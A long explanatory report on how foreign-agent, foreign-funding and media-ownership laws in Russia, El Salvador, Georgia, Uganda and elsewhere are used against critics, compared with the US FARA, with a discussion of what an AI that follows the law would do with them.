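# Foreign-agent, NGO-funding and media-ownership laws used to silence opposition, and what an AI that follows the law would do with them

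## How a law can silence critics, and what it means for an AI to follow the law

A foreign-agent law makes people or groups with foreign funding or ties register with the state, label themselves, or report as agents of foreign interests. Governments in Russia, Nicaragua, Georgia and elsewhere have used such laws against organisations that criticise them, along with rules on foreign grants and on who may own newspapers and broadcasters. Because parliaments pass these laws by vote and officials apply them through forms, deadlines and fines, they are a difficult case for some researchers' proposal that AI systems should obey the law.

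El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, passed a foreign-agent law in May 2025. Everyone who receives any foreign money must register and must declare the fact in every public communication, according to Pousadela's *Cutting civil society’s lifeline* (2025), a report from CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society groups. The state takes 30 per cent of each foreign grant in tax. Registered groups may not pursue "activities with political or other purposes" that seek to "affect the public order", phrases the law leaves vague. The deadline to register was in September 2025, and by October the Association of Journalists of El Salvador and the human-rights group Cristosal had closed their offices in the country. They faced other pressures too. humanrightsdefenders.blog's *Uganda to follow bad example with foreign agent law?* (2026) reprints a July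 2025 statement in which 22 organisations list the law alongside the detention of well-known lawyers and a prolonged state of exception.

### Four legal tools

Labelling requires a group to put an official description of itself on its website and publications. Human Rights Watch lists some of the wordings, including "foreign agents", "foreign representatives" and "organizations serving the interests of a foreign power". Foreign money usually triggers the requirement, often in combination with "political activity", which under these laws can include opinion polls, legal commentary and election monitoring. Georgia's 2024 law applies from 20 per cent of a group's funding, and Kyrgyzstan's from any amount. The label itself causes some of the damage, because in Russia "foreign agent" has meant "spy" since Soviet times, and audits and exclusions cause the rest. OFFNews' *Парламентът не стигна до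 гласуване на закона за чуждестранните агенти* describes a bill before Bulgaria's parliament that would cover anyone who takes 1,000 euros a year from abroad for certain public activities. The state could then keep those it registers out of schools, universities, lobbying and election campaigns.

Under a licensing law, a group can accept foreign grants only with the state's permission. India requires this under its Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, and Georgia added a similar rule in April 2025. A group that loses permission still legally exists but may be unable to pay its staff. A tax can have a similar effect by making foreign funding more expensive, as in El Salvador.

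Governments can influence newsrooms by controlling who owns them. A law can cap foreign ownership, tax officials can pressure an owner into selling, and a government can direct state advertising to outlets whose owners support it. The result is called media capture, in which a government or its allies control the news through ownership, money or regulation, without formal censorship. A captured newspaper may keep its title and most of its staff.

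An outright ban closes an organisation or makes it an offence to take part in its work, as Russia's separate status of "undesirable organisation" does. Nicaragua has gone furthest with closures. According to Pousadela, it has shut over 5,600 organisations, roughly 80 per cent of those that once operated there, including 1,500 on a single day in August 2024.

Governments combine these tools, and breaching a minor duty can lead to a ban. On 18 November 2026, Azerbaijan's parliament approved amendments to the country's law on NGOs (non-governmental organisations, meaning any non-profit group independent of the state). Until then only a court could suspend an NGO. According to *В Азербайджане расширят основания для приостановления деятельности и ликвидации НПО*, a report on the bill's third reading by the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, the executive would now be able to do so for up to a year.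 One new ground is a late filing, where the state register still does not show the change three months after the term of an NGO's director or board ends. A suspended NGO may do little except pay its taxes and fines, meet existing contracts and correct the fault. If it carries on any other activity, a court may dissolve it. Human Rights Watch reports that existing groups would also have 30 days to rewrite their charters and reapply for registration, and that the minimum capital for a foundation would rise tenfold, to 100,000 manats (about 59,000 US dollars).

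### How the laws spread

The term "foreign agent" comes from the United States, where Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 to expose Nazi propaganda. The Act now requires people who act under the direction or control of a foreign principal (a foreign government, party, company or person) to disclose the fact. Laws against domestic critics came later. Zimbabwe's ruling party passed a bill in 2004, and although President Robert Mugabe never signed it, the draft circulated among African lawmakers. In 2009 Ethiopia enacted a similar law, which classed any group with more than 10 per cent foreign funding as foreign and barred it from human-rights work. Russia's law of July 2012, which followed mass protests over Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency, became the model for other countries.

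CIVICUS names four countries that have recently adopted foreign-agent laws after Russia: Nicaragua in 2020, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan in 2024, and El Salvador in 2025. The list is short because it covers only laws that use the "foreign agent" label. Hungary had a labelling law from 2017. Zimbabwe finally imposed similar controls in April 2025 without using the term, and Slovakia dropped the label from its bill that spring but kept reporting duties for groups with an income above 35,000 euros. When it includes such measures, CIVICUS refers to dozens of countries.

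Uganda joined them in 2026. A minister introduced the Protection of Sovereignty Bill on 15 April, parliament passed it on 5 May, and President Yoweri Museveni signed it on 16 May. The first draft counted Ugandan citizens living abroad as foreigners, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026), and would have required people who received money from abroad to register as foreign agents. The World Bank objected, and the governor of the central bank warned of economic disaster because families depend on remittances. Parliament then limited the registration requirement to money for political purposes that advance foreign interests, according to Premium Times' *Ugandan President signs controversial bill to curb foreign influence, political funding*. It also exempted medical, academic and faith-based institutions, but kept the offence of promoting "the interests of a foreigner against those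 of Uganda". Africanews' *Uganda parliament passes controversial ‘Sovereignty Bill' after amendments* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as 20 years, while allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), an analysis from the month after the signing, gives ten.

Some of these attempts fail. Ukraine repealed its law within weeks in January 2014, under pressure from mass protests. Ethiopia replaced its law in 2019 after a change of government, and Hungary repealed its 2017 law after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020. Bulgaria's parliament has rejected a bill from the far-right party Revival five times. Mediapool's *Законът за "чуждестранните агенти" отново стигна до пленарна зала* (2026) reports that parliament debated a sixth version on 2 December 2026 and adjourned without a vote.

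### What the governments give as their reasons

Almost every government with such a law cites sovereignty, transparency and security to justify it. Museveni said that Uganda's Act would strengthen the country against external interference in its governance and security. His government's supporters add that a sovereign state has a right to monitor foreign influence and to know who funds the organisations working on its territory (Kabayo 2026, *Who will be first victim as Museveni signs Sovereignty law*). Azerbaijan's amendments refer to money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Angola's government defended a law on NGOs in January 2026 by pointing to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering.

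These reasons have some basis. Australia passed its law in 2018 after intelligence reports of Chinese political donations worth millions. The European Commission proposed a register in December 2023, after allegations that Qatar had tried to buy influence in the European Parliament and after repeated Russian campaigns aimed at European voters. Civil society groups objected that the proposal's definitions were too broad, and the EU shelved it. Human Rights Watch, a persistent critic of foreign-agent laws, accepts that tracking the influence of money in politics is a legitimate aim.

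Critics dispute whether the laws serve that aim. CIVICUS notes that groups with foreign grants already report in detail to their donors, while governments that take foreign money face no equivalent duty. Israel's 2016 transparency law, for example, covers organisations that receive more than half of their funding from foreign governments, but leaves out private donors abroad. Of the 27 organisations it immediately affected, 25 were human-rights groups critical of Israeli policy towards Palestinians. A few months earlier, the campaign group Peace Now had found that 94 per cent of the financial support to nine prominent right-wing organisations was hidden from the public. A rule covering all foreign money would have applied to groups on both sides.

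### Valid procedure and the quality of law

Political scientists and lawyers use the term autocratic legalism for the wider pattern in which leaders use valid legal procedures to weaken the checks on their own power. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele helped popularize the term in a 2018 article. Such a leader typically wins an election and then uses the resulting majority in parliament. Parliament creates an agency or a register, the agency issues notices, and the courts confirm the fines. Every one of these steps may be legal. Georgia followed the constitutional steps in 2024, when parliament passed its law by 84 votes to 30, the president vetoed it, and parliament overrode the veto. The lawmakers of Republika Srpska, one of the two entities that make up Bosnia and Herzegovina, used an expedited procedure for their law in February 2025, immediately after a court had sentenced their president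 to prison.

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state restrict speech or association only where the restriction is "prescribed by law", and the European Court of Human Rights has held that correct enactment alone does not meet this condition. In its 1979 *Sunday Times* judgment, the Court held that people must be able to find the rule, and that it must be clear enough for them to foresee, with legal advice if need be, how it will affect them. From 1984, when it ruled on police telephone tapping in *Malone v. the United Kingdom*, it also required that the law protect people against arbitrary use of the power it grants. Together these conditions make up the quality-of-law test.

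Angola's Constitutional Court has rejected NGO rules both because the wrong body made them and because of their content. In 2017 it struck down a presidential decree on NGOs because only parliament could regulate them. Parliament passed the 2026 law by 106 votes to 77, but the court voided parts of three articles for breaching legal certainty and freedom of association. The Rio Times' *Angola Court Voids Parts of New NGO Law* (2026) reported the decision on 10 November.

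A bill in Iran would struggle to meet the basic condition of clarity. Parliament approved its outline by 183 votes to 4 on 16 August 2026, and the details were still open a month later. It prohibits "any activity or communication" that results in a violation of independence, national unity, Islamic principles or national sovereignty, and the penalties include up to 30 years in prison. An academic invited to a conference abroad cannot know beforehand whether she will commit an offence by accepting. The main objection in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran's Sweeping New Bill Threatens to Isolate Its People From the World* (2026) is that the authorities can decide after the fact what the crime was. Such wording also lets officials choose whom to pursue, which lawyers call enforcer discretion.

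A precise law can still be harsh. El Salvador's 30 per cent tax and Azerbaijan's new capital requirement are clear, so the foreseeability condition alone would probably not stop either of them. Human-rights courts therefore also ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights considered those questions when it ruled against Russia's law in June 2022, and found that foreign funding of a group does not in itself endanger a state's security. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Court belongs, and ignored the judgment.

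### Four roles for an AI

A legality-following AI uses the law in force to decide what it may and may not do. The idea is attractive because law is public and settles, for practical purposes, many questions on which people disagree. Under this approach, the system's obligations in the cases above depend on whom it works for.

A state could use AI to enforce these laws. Enforcing Azerbaijan's rule on expired terms of office takes little more than comparing two dates, so software could check every registered NGO overnight. Deciding what counts as "political activity" takes judgement, but a ministry could give a language model a group's publications and ask whether they qualify.

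A complier works for a company or organisation that the law binds. A bill that Hungary's government introduced in May 2025 would require banks to report and block foreign transfers to listed organisations, and a bank would naturally pass that duty to an automated system. Compliers tend to over-comply, removing or refusing more than the law requires to avoid risk, as a bank loses very little by mistakenly blocking a harmless grant.

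An official might ask an AI to draft a transparency bill with a 1,000-euro threshold, a list of exempt sectors and a scale of fines. The request would be lawful almost anywhere, because writing a bill breaks no law even if the bill would breach the constitution once in force.

An adviser works for the people the law targets, who may want to know whether they must register or how to stay outside the definition. After Israel's law passed, the human-rights groups B'Tselem and Breaking the Silence kept their funding from foreign governments just under the threshold, and in Kyrgyzstan some organisations re-registered as businesses. The statutes allowed both moves, and an AI that follows the law could explain them. Six Georgian groups that received inspection letters in August 2025 refused to comply at all, and it is much less clear what such an AI could do for them.

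In each of these roles, an AI that asks only whether a rule is valid domestic law will usually conclude that it is, because a body with formal power to legislate enacted every law in these cases. The procedure was sometimes flawed, as in Kyrgyzstan, where deputies voted on behalf of absent colleagues, but the laws still took effect. If the AI also asks whether the rule complies with the constitution or a human-rights treaty, it takes on a question that Angola's Constitutional Court considered from April to November 2026, and on which the Russian government and the European Court of Human Rights still give opposite answers.

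## The United States Foreign Agents Registration Act and the governments that cite it

Human Rights Watch notes that the Kremlin and others often describe their foreign-agent laws as a reply in kind to the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The comparison fails on a central point, because FARA applies to people who act for a foreign principal, while Russian-style laws can apply to anyone with foreign support. But FARA's wording covers much more than lobbyists for foreign governments, and in 2025 President Donald Trump told investigators to use it against NGOs.

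### From 1938 to the amendment of 1966

In 1938 Congress chose to expose propagandists rather than ban them. It hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter them, according to *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, an introduction to the Act by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. Until 1966 an American organisation could count as a foreign principal if another foreign principal subsidised it, even partly, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the US Code.

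The Justice Department used the early Act against the Peace Information Center, which the writer W.E.B. Du Bois and other activists founded in April 1950. The center circulated the Stockholm Peace Appeal, a call for an absolute ban on atomic weapons. More than 2.5 million people in the United States signed it. The department saw the appeal as part of a foreign-directed propaganda campaign and told the center to register as a "publicity agent" of the international committee behind it. The center replied that it was an American organisation, responsible only to itself.

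A grand jury then indicted Du Bois and four other officers, who each faced up to five years in prison, according to Mondaq's *A Look Back*, a lawyers' account of the case. At the trial in November 1951, prosecutors argued that the supposed foreign principal need not have known of the relationship. The judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence as soon as the prosecution rested. The center had closed long before the trial because newspapers had portrayed its officers as Soviet sympathisers.

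Congress rewrote the definition of an agent in 1966. Since then, the government has had to show that an alleged agent carried out certain activities on behalf of foreign interests, as well as having foreign connections, according to the official note on GovInfo, the US government's document service. Russia's 2012 law, which combined foreign money with "political activity", is arguably closer to the American law of 1951 than to today's.

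### Who must register today

The present Act, which the Justice Department's *FARA Index and Act* sets out in full, has a test in two parts. A person must first stand in a certain relationship to a foreign principal, either as its agent, representative, employee or servant, or by acting "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of one. The person must also do one of four things for it within the United States:

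- engage in political activities;
- work as its publicist, information officer or political consultant;
- raise, collect or pay out money;
- represent its interests before American officials.

If a foundation in Paris gives an American environmental group a grant for a campaign that the group designed itself, the grant alone does not make the group an agent. But if the group presses Congress to reject a bill because the foundation asked it to, the group may well meet both parts of the test, even if the foundation has no link to the French government.

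Someone who acts at the request of an intermediary can also be an agent if a foreign principal finances that intermediary's activities "in whole or in major part". "Political activities" include anything a person intends or expects to influence any section of the American public on domestic or foreign policy. That definition is about as broad as those critics attack in Russia and Kyrgyzstan.

Exemptions considerably limit the Act's reach. They cover diplomats, lawyers appearing in court, private and nonpolitical trade, and collections for medical aid, food and clothing. People who engage only in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic work are also exempt, but lose the exemption if they engage in political activities. Agents of private foreign clients may instead register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the general law on lobbyists. The exemption most important to nonprofits,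 section 613(d)(2), covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". American news organisations fall outside the definition of an agent for their journalism if Americans own at least 80 per cent of them and no foreign principal finances or directs them.

An agent without an exemption must register within ten days. The agent files a registration statement under oath, listing employees, contracts, foreign principals, and money received and spent, and must update it every six months. Anyone may inspect it. Materials that the agent distributes for the foreign principal must carry a conspicuous statement saying so. The label therefore identifies a client and applies to the work done for that client. By contrast, Just Security's *The Spreading Impact of Restrictive 'Foreign Agent' Laws* reports that NGOs on Kyrgyzstan's register must mark all their materials and services as coming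 from a "foreign representative".

A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. The Act sets the maximum fine at $10,000, but the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives $250,000 because a general sentencing law has raised the limit for serious crimes. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order someone to register or to stop acting as an agent. Someone who registers may continue the same work for the same principal. The Act does not tax foreign grants or keep registrants out of schools.

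### Russia, Georgia and others

The deputies who sponsored Russia's foreign-agent law in the summer of 2012 presented it as the equivalent of FARA. In November 2017, the US Justice Department made the company behind the American channel of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, register under FARA. Within two weeks, Russia had a law that allowed it to designate foreign media outlets as foreign agents, and its officials presented the law as retaliation in kind.

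Russia had been applying the label to its own NGOs for five years before it restricted broadcasters funded by the American government, so retaliation might explain that restriction but not the earlier use of the label. Human Rights Watch counts polling organisations and groups working on HIV prevention and diabetes care among those that closed or lost most of their activity under the law. The dispute over RT involved no comparable organisations.

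Nicaragua's governing party compared its 2020 law with FARA, and Bukele did the same when he first proposed a foreign-agent law for El Salvador in 2021. Neither country's law follows the American one closely. Kyrgyzstan's law shares 90 per cent of its wording with Russia's 2012 text, according to Just Security. Georgia's ruling party, by contrast, enacted a near-verbatim copy of FARA in 2025, after passing a law based on funding in 2024.

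Human Rights Watch reports that Georgia's ruling party and the authorities in Republika Srpska also cited the European Commission's 2023 proposal in support of their own foreign-agent legislation. The Commission proposed a register of paid work representing foreign states' interests, and receiving foreign money would not have been enough to bring a group within it. Human Rights Watch objects to narrow laws of this kind partly because they give repressive governments something to cite.

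### How far the wording reaches

Just Security, like most critics of Russian-style laws, treats FARA as a plain disclosure rule. American lawyers who advise on compliance are more concerned about it. Covington's *FARA* (2026), a guide from a large law firm, says that the law, if read literally, could require registration for routine activities of charities, think tanks, universities and advocacy groups. The problem is the word "request" in the statute, since organisations that work together across borders constantly make requests of each other.

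For years the Justice Department limited the problem through its reading of the exemption in section 613(d)(2). Under regulations dating from 2003, it in practice let agents of private foreign organisations rely on the exemption unless a foreign government or political party directed their work, or the work directly promoted that government's or party's interests. In its last year the Biden administration began asking instead whether foreign or domestic interests predominated, even where the foreign interest was private. It included that test in a proposed rule, the Justice Department's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* (2024), published in the Federal Register in January 2025.

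The department has applied the proposed rule before making it final. In October 2025 it published 17 advisory opinions, its answers to people who ask whether they must register, and removed them from its website within a week. *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one from 11 October 2024. Someone planned to advocate in the United States, on behalf of a foreign NGO, for changes to a foreign country's fossil fuel industry. The department refused the exemption because the work "would only incidentally serve domestic interests".

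In another opinion, dated 16 October 2024, the department told an American nonprofit to register because of a conference it had agreed with a foreign research institute to hold abroad. Their contract required the nonprofit to pay the travel costs of American policymakers and journalists, which it planned to do with its own money. The department's only ground for finding an agency relationship was the part of the Act that covers people who disburse funds in a foreign principal's interest.

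These opinions do not all reach the same result. In June 2025 the department exempted an American nonprofit founded to continue a foreign organisation's mission, because its work dealt entirely with harms in the United States. Still, Morrison Foerster concludes that an American organisation may create an agency relationship by taking foreign money to further certain activities at home. An adviser who relied only on the usual summary, that FARA ignores funding, would miss this risk.

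### Enforcement since 2025

The US government brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015, then charged more than 20 people and entities in 2018 alone, according to Fox News' *Trump flips script on left*. Conservatives complained that prosecutors had turned a paperwork offence into a weapon against Trump's associates, including his former campaign chairman Paul Manafort.

On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage" and to concentrate on civil enforcement. Mondaq's *FARA Enforcement Update* (2025) reports that, because of the new policy, prosecutors asked to drop their charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, a Democrat, under a related ban on public officials acting as foreign agents. A judge granted the request in August 2025.

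In late September 2025 Trump issued a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence. It directed the FBI-led Joint Terrorism Task Forces to pursue FARA and money-laundering charges against NGOs, Americans living abroad, and Americans with "close ties" to foreign governments, citizens or foundations, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The memorandum did not change the legal test, and Bondi left FARA out of her December instructions for carrying it out. Still, a guide for nonprofits on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, warns that prosecutors could later use the memorandum for large-scale enforcement.

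Investigators have since looked into the funding of left-wing groups. In July 2026 CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* reported that a grand jury in New York was examining Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman who finances American nonprofits. The inquiry began with possible FARA violations and grew to include tax. Prosecutors had not charged him at the time of the report. His network reportedly promotes Beijing's positions, and the anti-war group Code Pink reportedly softened its line on China after receiving his money. These reports are a reason to investigate whether anyone directs him, but they do not establish that anyone does.

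On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued a public reminder about FARA and section 951, a criminal statute on unregistered agents of foreign governments. The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes the department's promise not to inhibit constitutionally protected speech. The department also said that people who demonstrate as agents of a foreign power, to advance its propaganda or other goals, may have to register. Izant and Turgeon (2026), in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*, treated the reminder as a notable departure. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) called it "a transparent attempt to criminalize and chill political dissent", referring to protests against the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. A protester who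 acts on her own beliefs has no duty to register, but a small organisation with a foreign partner might cancel an event to avoid having to prove that it was acting independently.

Prosecutors did allege covert work for a foreign government in three recent cases, and this is the conduct that FARA's defenders say it exists to expose. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera and his associate Esther Nuhfer of secretly lobbying for Venezuela's government under a $50 million contract, according to *FARA's Future*, an article on Mondaq by the law firm WilmerHale. The same month Eileen Wang, mayor of Arcadia in California, pleaded guilty under section 951 to running a supposed news website at the direction of Chinese officials. Prosecutors had also charged Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, with acting for South Korea. Two weeks before her trial they agreed to suspend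 the case for 12 months and drop it if she keeps to the conditions, as Caplin & Drysdale's *DOJ Defers Prosecution In Sue Mi Terry Case* (2026) explains.

In August 2026 the Justice Department said it was considering a final rule that would adopt many, but not all, of the changes to the FARA regulations it proposed in January 2025. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department expects to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly rely on. The department did not mention nonprofits in that connection or give a publication date for the rule.

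Some legislators want foreign funding alone to be enough to require registration. The FRONT Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require certain tax-exempt organisations to register if they receive money from a "foreign country of concern", according to *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This would bring American law closer to Georgia's 2024 law, but only for money from listed countries.

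Several states have passed their own versions, which lawyers call "baby FARA" laws. Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, Nebraska and Texas have done so since the start of 2025, according to the nonprofit guide on Mondaq. Most of these laws apply only to work for foreign principals from designated adversaries, such as China or Cuba. They also generally omit the federal exemptions, so a university project exempt from federal registration may have to register in one of these states.

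### When a user says that the United States has the same law

Suppose an official asks an AI system to help defend a bill and says nobody can object because the United States has the same law. The AI should check that claim by comparing what triggers registration under each text, what the label covers and what a registered group may no longer do. El Salvador's law differs from the American one on all three points, since funding triggers registration, the label is a blanket one and the law limits political activity.

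The AI would also mislead the user if it called FARA a harmless transparency rule. It should acknowledge the breadth of the word "request", the trial of Du Bois and the 2026 warning about demonstrations. These are reasons to criticise FARA, but they do not make another country's law any better. A user in Tbilisi or San Salvador who knows this history would rightly distrust an assistant that left it out.

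An AI that follows the law would look to Russian or Nicaraguan law, not the US Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), to decide whether a law is in force in those countries. FARA may help it judge whether a restriction is necessary, since the Act shows that a state can pursue covert foreign influence without treating every foreign grant as evidence of control. Officials who cite FARA to defend Georgia's 2025 copy have a stronger argument, because the wording is almost the same. The AI would then have to compare how prosecutors and courts in Georgia and the United States apply the two laws.

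## Russia's foreign-agent laws, 2012 to 2026

Russian deputies presented their 2012 law as the equivalent of FARA, and its main duties, which were to register, report and carry a label, did resemble disclosure rules. Law 121-FZ, which parliament passed that July, covered only NGOs that received foreign money, in any amount, and engaged in "political activity". Amendments since then have dropped the foreign-funding requirement, extended the status to any person or group in any country, and added bans on teaching, advertising and standing for office.

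### Who can be a foreign agent

Law 121-FZ relied on NGOs to register themselves. Few did, and in 2014 parliament let the Justice Ministry add groups to the register without their consent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Legislative Minefield*. The ministry has designated groups this way ever since, without prior court review. Groups can sue afterwards, but few have won.

The original text defined political activity as organising political actions to influence the decisions of state bodies, or shaping public opinion for that purpose. In 2016 parliament adopted a longer definition, which covers attempts to influence the "formation of government bodies" or state policy through methods that include public debates, opinion surveys, legal analysis, research, election monitoring and petitions to officials. Science, culture, health care, social welfare, the environment and charity are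 supposedly exempt, but officials have counted HIV prevention, letters defending wildlife habitats and a submission to a UN treaty body as political. In Saratov an NGO that helped people with diabetes closed in 2019, after a complaint from a "concerned medical student" led to an inspection, designation as a foreign agent and a fine.

The law set no minimum for foreign funding, so even a tiny donation could lead to a group being listed. In October 2020 the Justice Ministry listed a voter-education group over a donation of 230 roubles (about 3 dollars), supposedly from a Moldovan citizen. The group's director said it had no way to check its donors' nationality. In August 2021 the ministry listed Golos, an independent election monitor, over about 200 roubles from an Armenian.

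A December 2020 law also counted foreign money received through Russian intermediaries as foreign funding. When the political analyst Yekaterina Shulman challenged her listing as a foreign agent in 2022, officials told her that her salary from the radio station Echo of Moscow was indirect foreign funding. The station's majority shareholder was a media company controlled by Gazprom, the state-owned gas company.

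Parliament also passed a law on foreign media in 2017, in response to RT's registration as a foreign agent in the United States, and worded it much more broadly than the dispute required. In 2019 it extended that law to individuals, including Russian citizens, who received foreign money and distributed material to the public. The Justice Ministry first used this power in December 2020, when it listed five people in one day, including the human-rights campaigner Lev Ponomarev and three journalists.

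Law 481-FZ, which parliament adopted the same month, created a further category for individuals who publish nothing. It also extended the rules to unregistered groups. Activists had been avoiding the rules by closing their NGOs and carrying on as informal movements, and the bill's sponsors said they wanted, among other things, to close this loophole.

In September 2021 more than 20 media outlets asked Putin to support requiring a minimum sum of foreign funding and a court hearing before any designation. That December, Putin told his human-rights council that the authorities should "act carefully" with the media. The next law, 255-FZ on control over "persons under foreign influence", instead tightened the rules. It passed in July 2022, took effect on 1 December and merged the separate categories of foreign agent into one.

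Under Law 255-FZ, a foreign agent is any person, organisation or informal group that has received foreign "support" or is under foreign "influence", and that also does at least one of four things:

- engages in political activity;
- gathers information about Russia's military;
- creates or distributes material for the public;
- funds any of this.

Support includes money, property and "other kinds of assistance", and the ministry has cited a platform for "promoting views and opinions" as an example of such assistance. Influence can be exerted through "coercion, persuasion and/or other means". Officials do not have to show that the influence caused the activity. The influence need not come directly from abroad, because the law also treats people influenced by a foreign source as sources themselves.

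The definition is made stranger by the fact that anyone it covers must still register themselves. A blogger persuaded by a foreign columnist would have to recognise this and report it to the ministry, or she could face a penalty for acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

The Federal Security Service (FSB) decides which military information the law covers. Its order of October 2021 lists 60 categories of unclassified information, including supplies for the armed forces and "observance of legality and morale" among the troops. The Soldiers' Mothers of St Petersburg, a group that assisted servicemen, suspended that work the same month. Under penalties parliament adopted in 2020, prosecutors could charge a person who gathered such information even if that person had no earlier administrative penalty.

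### The ministry's reasons

Almost every Friday the Justice Ministry adds names to the register and publishes a few sentences about each. On 20 November 2026 it added eight, including Krasny Temnik, an online outlet that belongs to Alexander Safronov, a Communist member of Krasnodar's city council. The ministry said the outlet had spread "unreliable information" about government decisions and the electoral system, called on people to join unauthorised rallies, and helped to distribute foreign agents' material. It mentioned no foreign money, sponsor or contact. Safronov must now label everything he publishes online under his own name, according to Kommersant's *Минюст обновил реестр иноагентов* (2026).

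The other seven entries had some connection abroad, though the ministry did not claim that these connections were financial. For instance, the managers of the news channel Buro work outside Russia, and all five individuals live abroad. Two weeks later, in its notice of 4 December, the ministry listed three more people and Side by Side, an LGBT project that it accused of "propaganda of LGBT relations".

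Together, the two notices give reasons for twelve designations. The ministry accused all twelve of spreading unreliable information about the authorities' decisions and of helping to create or distribute foreign agents' material. It accused nine of opposing the war in Ukraine. It did not accuse any of the twelve of receiving foreign money.

These notices are short, and the ministry may hold evidence that it does not publish. But deputy justice minister Oleg Sviridenko said that only 4 per cent of those designated in 2025 had received foreign funding, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma tightens rules for ‘foreign agents’* (2026). OVD-Info, a Russian human-rights group that tracks political arrests, counted 215 designations that year, 178 of them of individuals. By that count, about nine of those designated would have received foreign funding.

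Every notice cites the handling of foreign agents' material, so each new entry on the register creates more material that can be a ground for listing whoever shares it. A great many Russians must have shared an article by a listed journalist or disputed a government decision, yet the ministry designates only about two hundred people and groups a year. The statute doesn't explain why the ministry picks those, and its wording covers so many people that it leaves the choice almost entirely to the ministry's discretion.

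If a Russian blogger asked an AI system that tried to follow Law 255-FZ whether she had to register, it could not reliably answer from the text, since almost anyone in contact with the outside world meets some part of the law's definition of a foreign agent. It could check whether her name was on the register. But if it relied on the register, it would be deferring to the Justice Ministry's choices, with no independent rule to check them against.

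### What follows designation

A person or group on the register faces duties and bans that Abramenko, a critic of the law, puts at 22 separate restrictions in a single article of the statute. Abramenko (2025), in *How the Kremlin's 'Foreign Agents' Law Strangled Freedom in Russia*, calls them the law's "ideological core". The main consequences are these:

- Foreign agents must put an official disclaimer on every publication and social media post, and must declare their status in letters to public and private bodies.
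- They must report to the ministry every quarter on foreign income and bank accounts, every six months on their activities and every year on their programmes. They must also undergo an annual audit.
- The ministry may carry out one planned inspection a year and any number of unplanned ones. A complaint from any person or organisation can be enough to start one.
- Foreign agents may not teach, produce material for children, organise public events or receive state grants.
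- They may not stand for office, join the civil service, serve on election commissions or donate to parties.
- They may not advertise, and nobody may advertise through them.
- Individuals must open special bank accounts for income from creative work, and can use the money only after the ministry lifts the status.

Many of these restrictions are recent, with the ban on advertising dating from March 2024 and the general ban on candidacy from May 2024. Vedomosti's *Минюст внес в реестр иноагентов интернет-издание «Рабкор»* (2026) lists the special accounts among the rules now in force. Early versions of the law made work under the label unpleasant and expensive, and the newer rules also make it difficult to earn a living from that work inside Russia.

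Inspections can take up much of a small group's time. The human-rights NGO Man and Law, in the Volga republic of Mari El, has been inspected 17 times since 2014. For the December 2022 inspection, it handed over more than 5,500 pages in response to 27 requests. Inspectors accused it of an "anti-war position on Ukraine", among other things, and a court ordered its closure in August 2023. A group's opponents can also prompt inspections. In 2019 the ministry inspected Ponomarev's organisation, For Human Rights, at the request of SERB, a far-right group that had repeatedly disrupted work at its office. According to Ponomarev, a scheduled inspection shortly beforehand had found no violations.

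The law also binds people who are not on the register. Since July 2023, anyone the authorities think has helped a foreign agent break the rules can face an inspection, a warning and a fine. Some bookshops wrap books by designated authors and mark them as adult content. Media outlets must label any foreign agent they mention, and since January 2025 courts have fined ordinary social media users for quoting one without the label. EUAA's *Foreign agents*, part of a country report by the EU's asylum agency, lists at least eight such cases by mid-April 2025. Technology companies receive labelling and removal orders, and some publishers use software to check texts against the register.

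Penalties start with fines of 30,000 to 50,000 roubles for an individual and 300,000 to 500,000 for an organisation. Prosecutors could once bring a criminal case only after two administrative violations within a year, but a law that took effect on 26 October 2025 reduced this to one, as The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Law Making It Easier to Prosecute ‘Foreign Agents’* reports. Someone fined for leaving the disclaimer off a post may therefore face up to two years in prison for a second omission. The deputies who proposed the change cited widespread noncompliance.

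### The amendments of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed further amendments, which the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law explains in its brief *Amendments to Russia’s Foreign Agents Legislation* (2026). Banks will have to hand over information on a foreign agent's accounts and transactions within three working days of an official request, starting 180 days after publication, around the end of 2026. The advertising ban now covers "social advertising", meaning public-interest messages such as health campaigns. Anyone whose application to leave the register fails must wait a year before reapplying.

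A more technical change may matter as much. The amendments exempt foreign-agent rules from Russia's general law on "mandatory requirements", which limits how officials may write, review and enforce rules for businesses and organisations. Ordinary administrative law gives some protection against unpredictable demands, and parliament has now excluded foreign agents from that protection by name.

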